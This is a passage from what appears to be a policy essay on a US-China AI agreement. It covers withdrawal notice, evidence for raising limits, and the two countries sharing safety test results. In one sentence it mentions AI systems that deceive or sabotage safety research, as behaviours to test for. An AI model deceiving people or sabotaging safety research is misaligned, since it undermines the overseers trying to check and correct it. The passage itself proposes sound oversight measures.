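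The agreement should specify what evidence would allow the limit to rise and who would judge that evidence. It should also require notice before a country withdraws. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice. A similar period in this agreement would give alignment teams time to finish their most important work and other governments time to prepare for a renewed race.

The United States and China could start sharing safety results before they agree on limits or data-centre inspections. Officials already plan to exchange testing methods, and they could include tests for deception and for AI that sabotages safety research. The incident channel could carry warnings about newly discovered faults in training as well as attacks in progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could approve both additions there.
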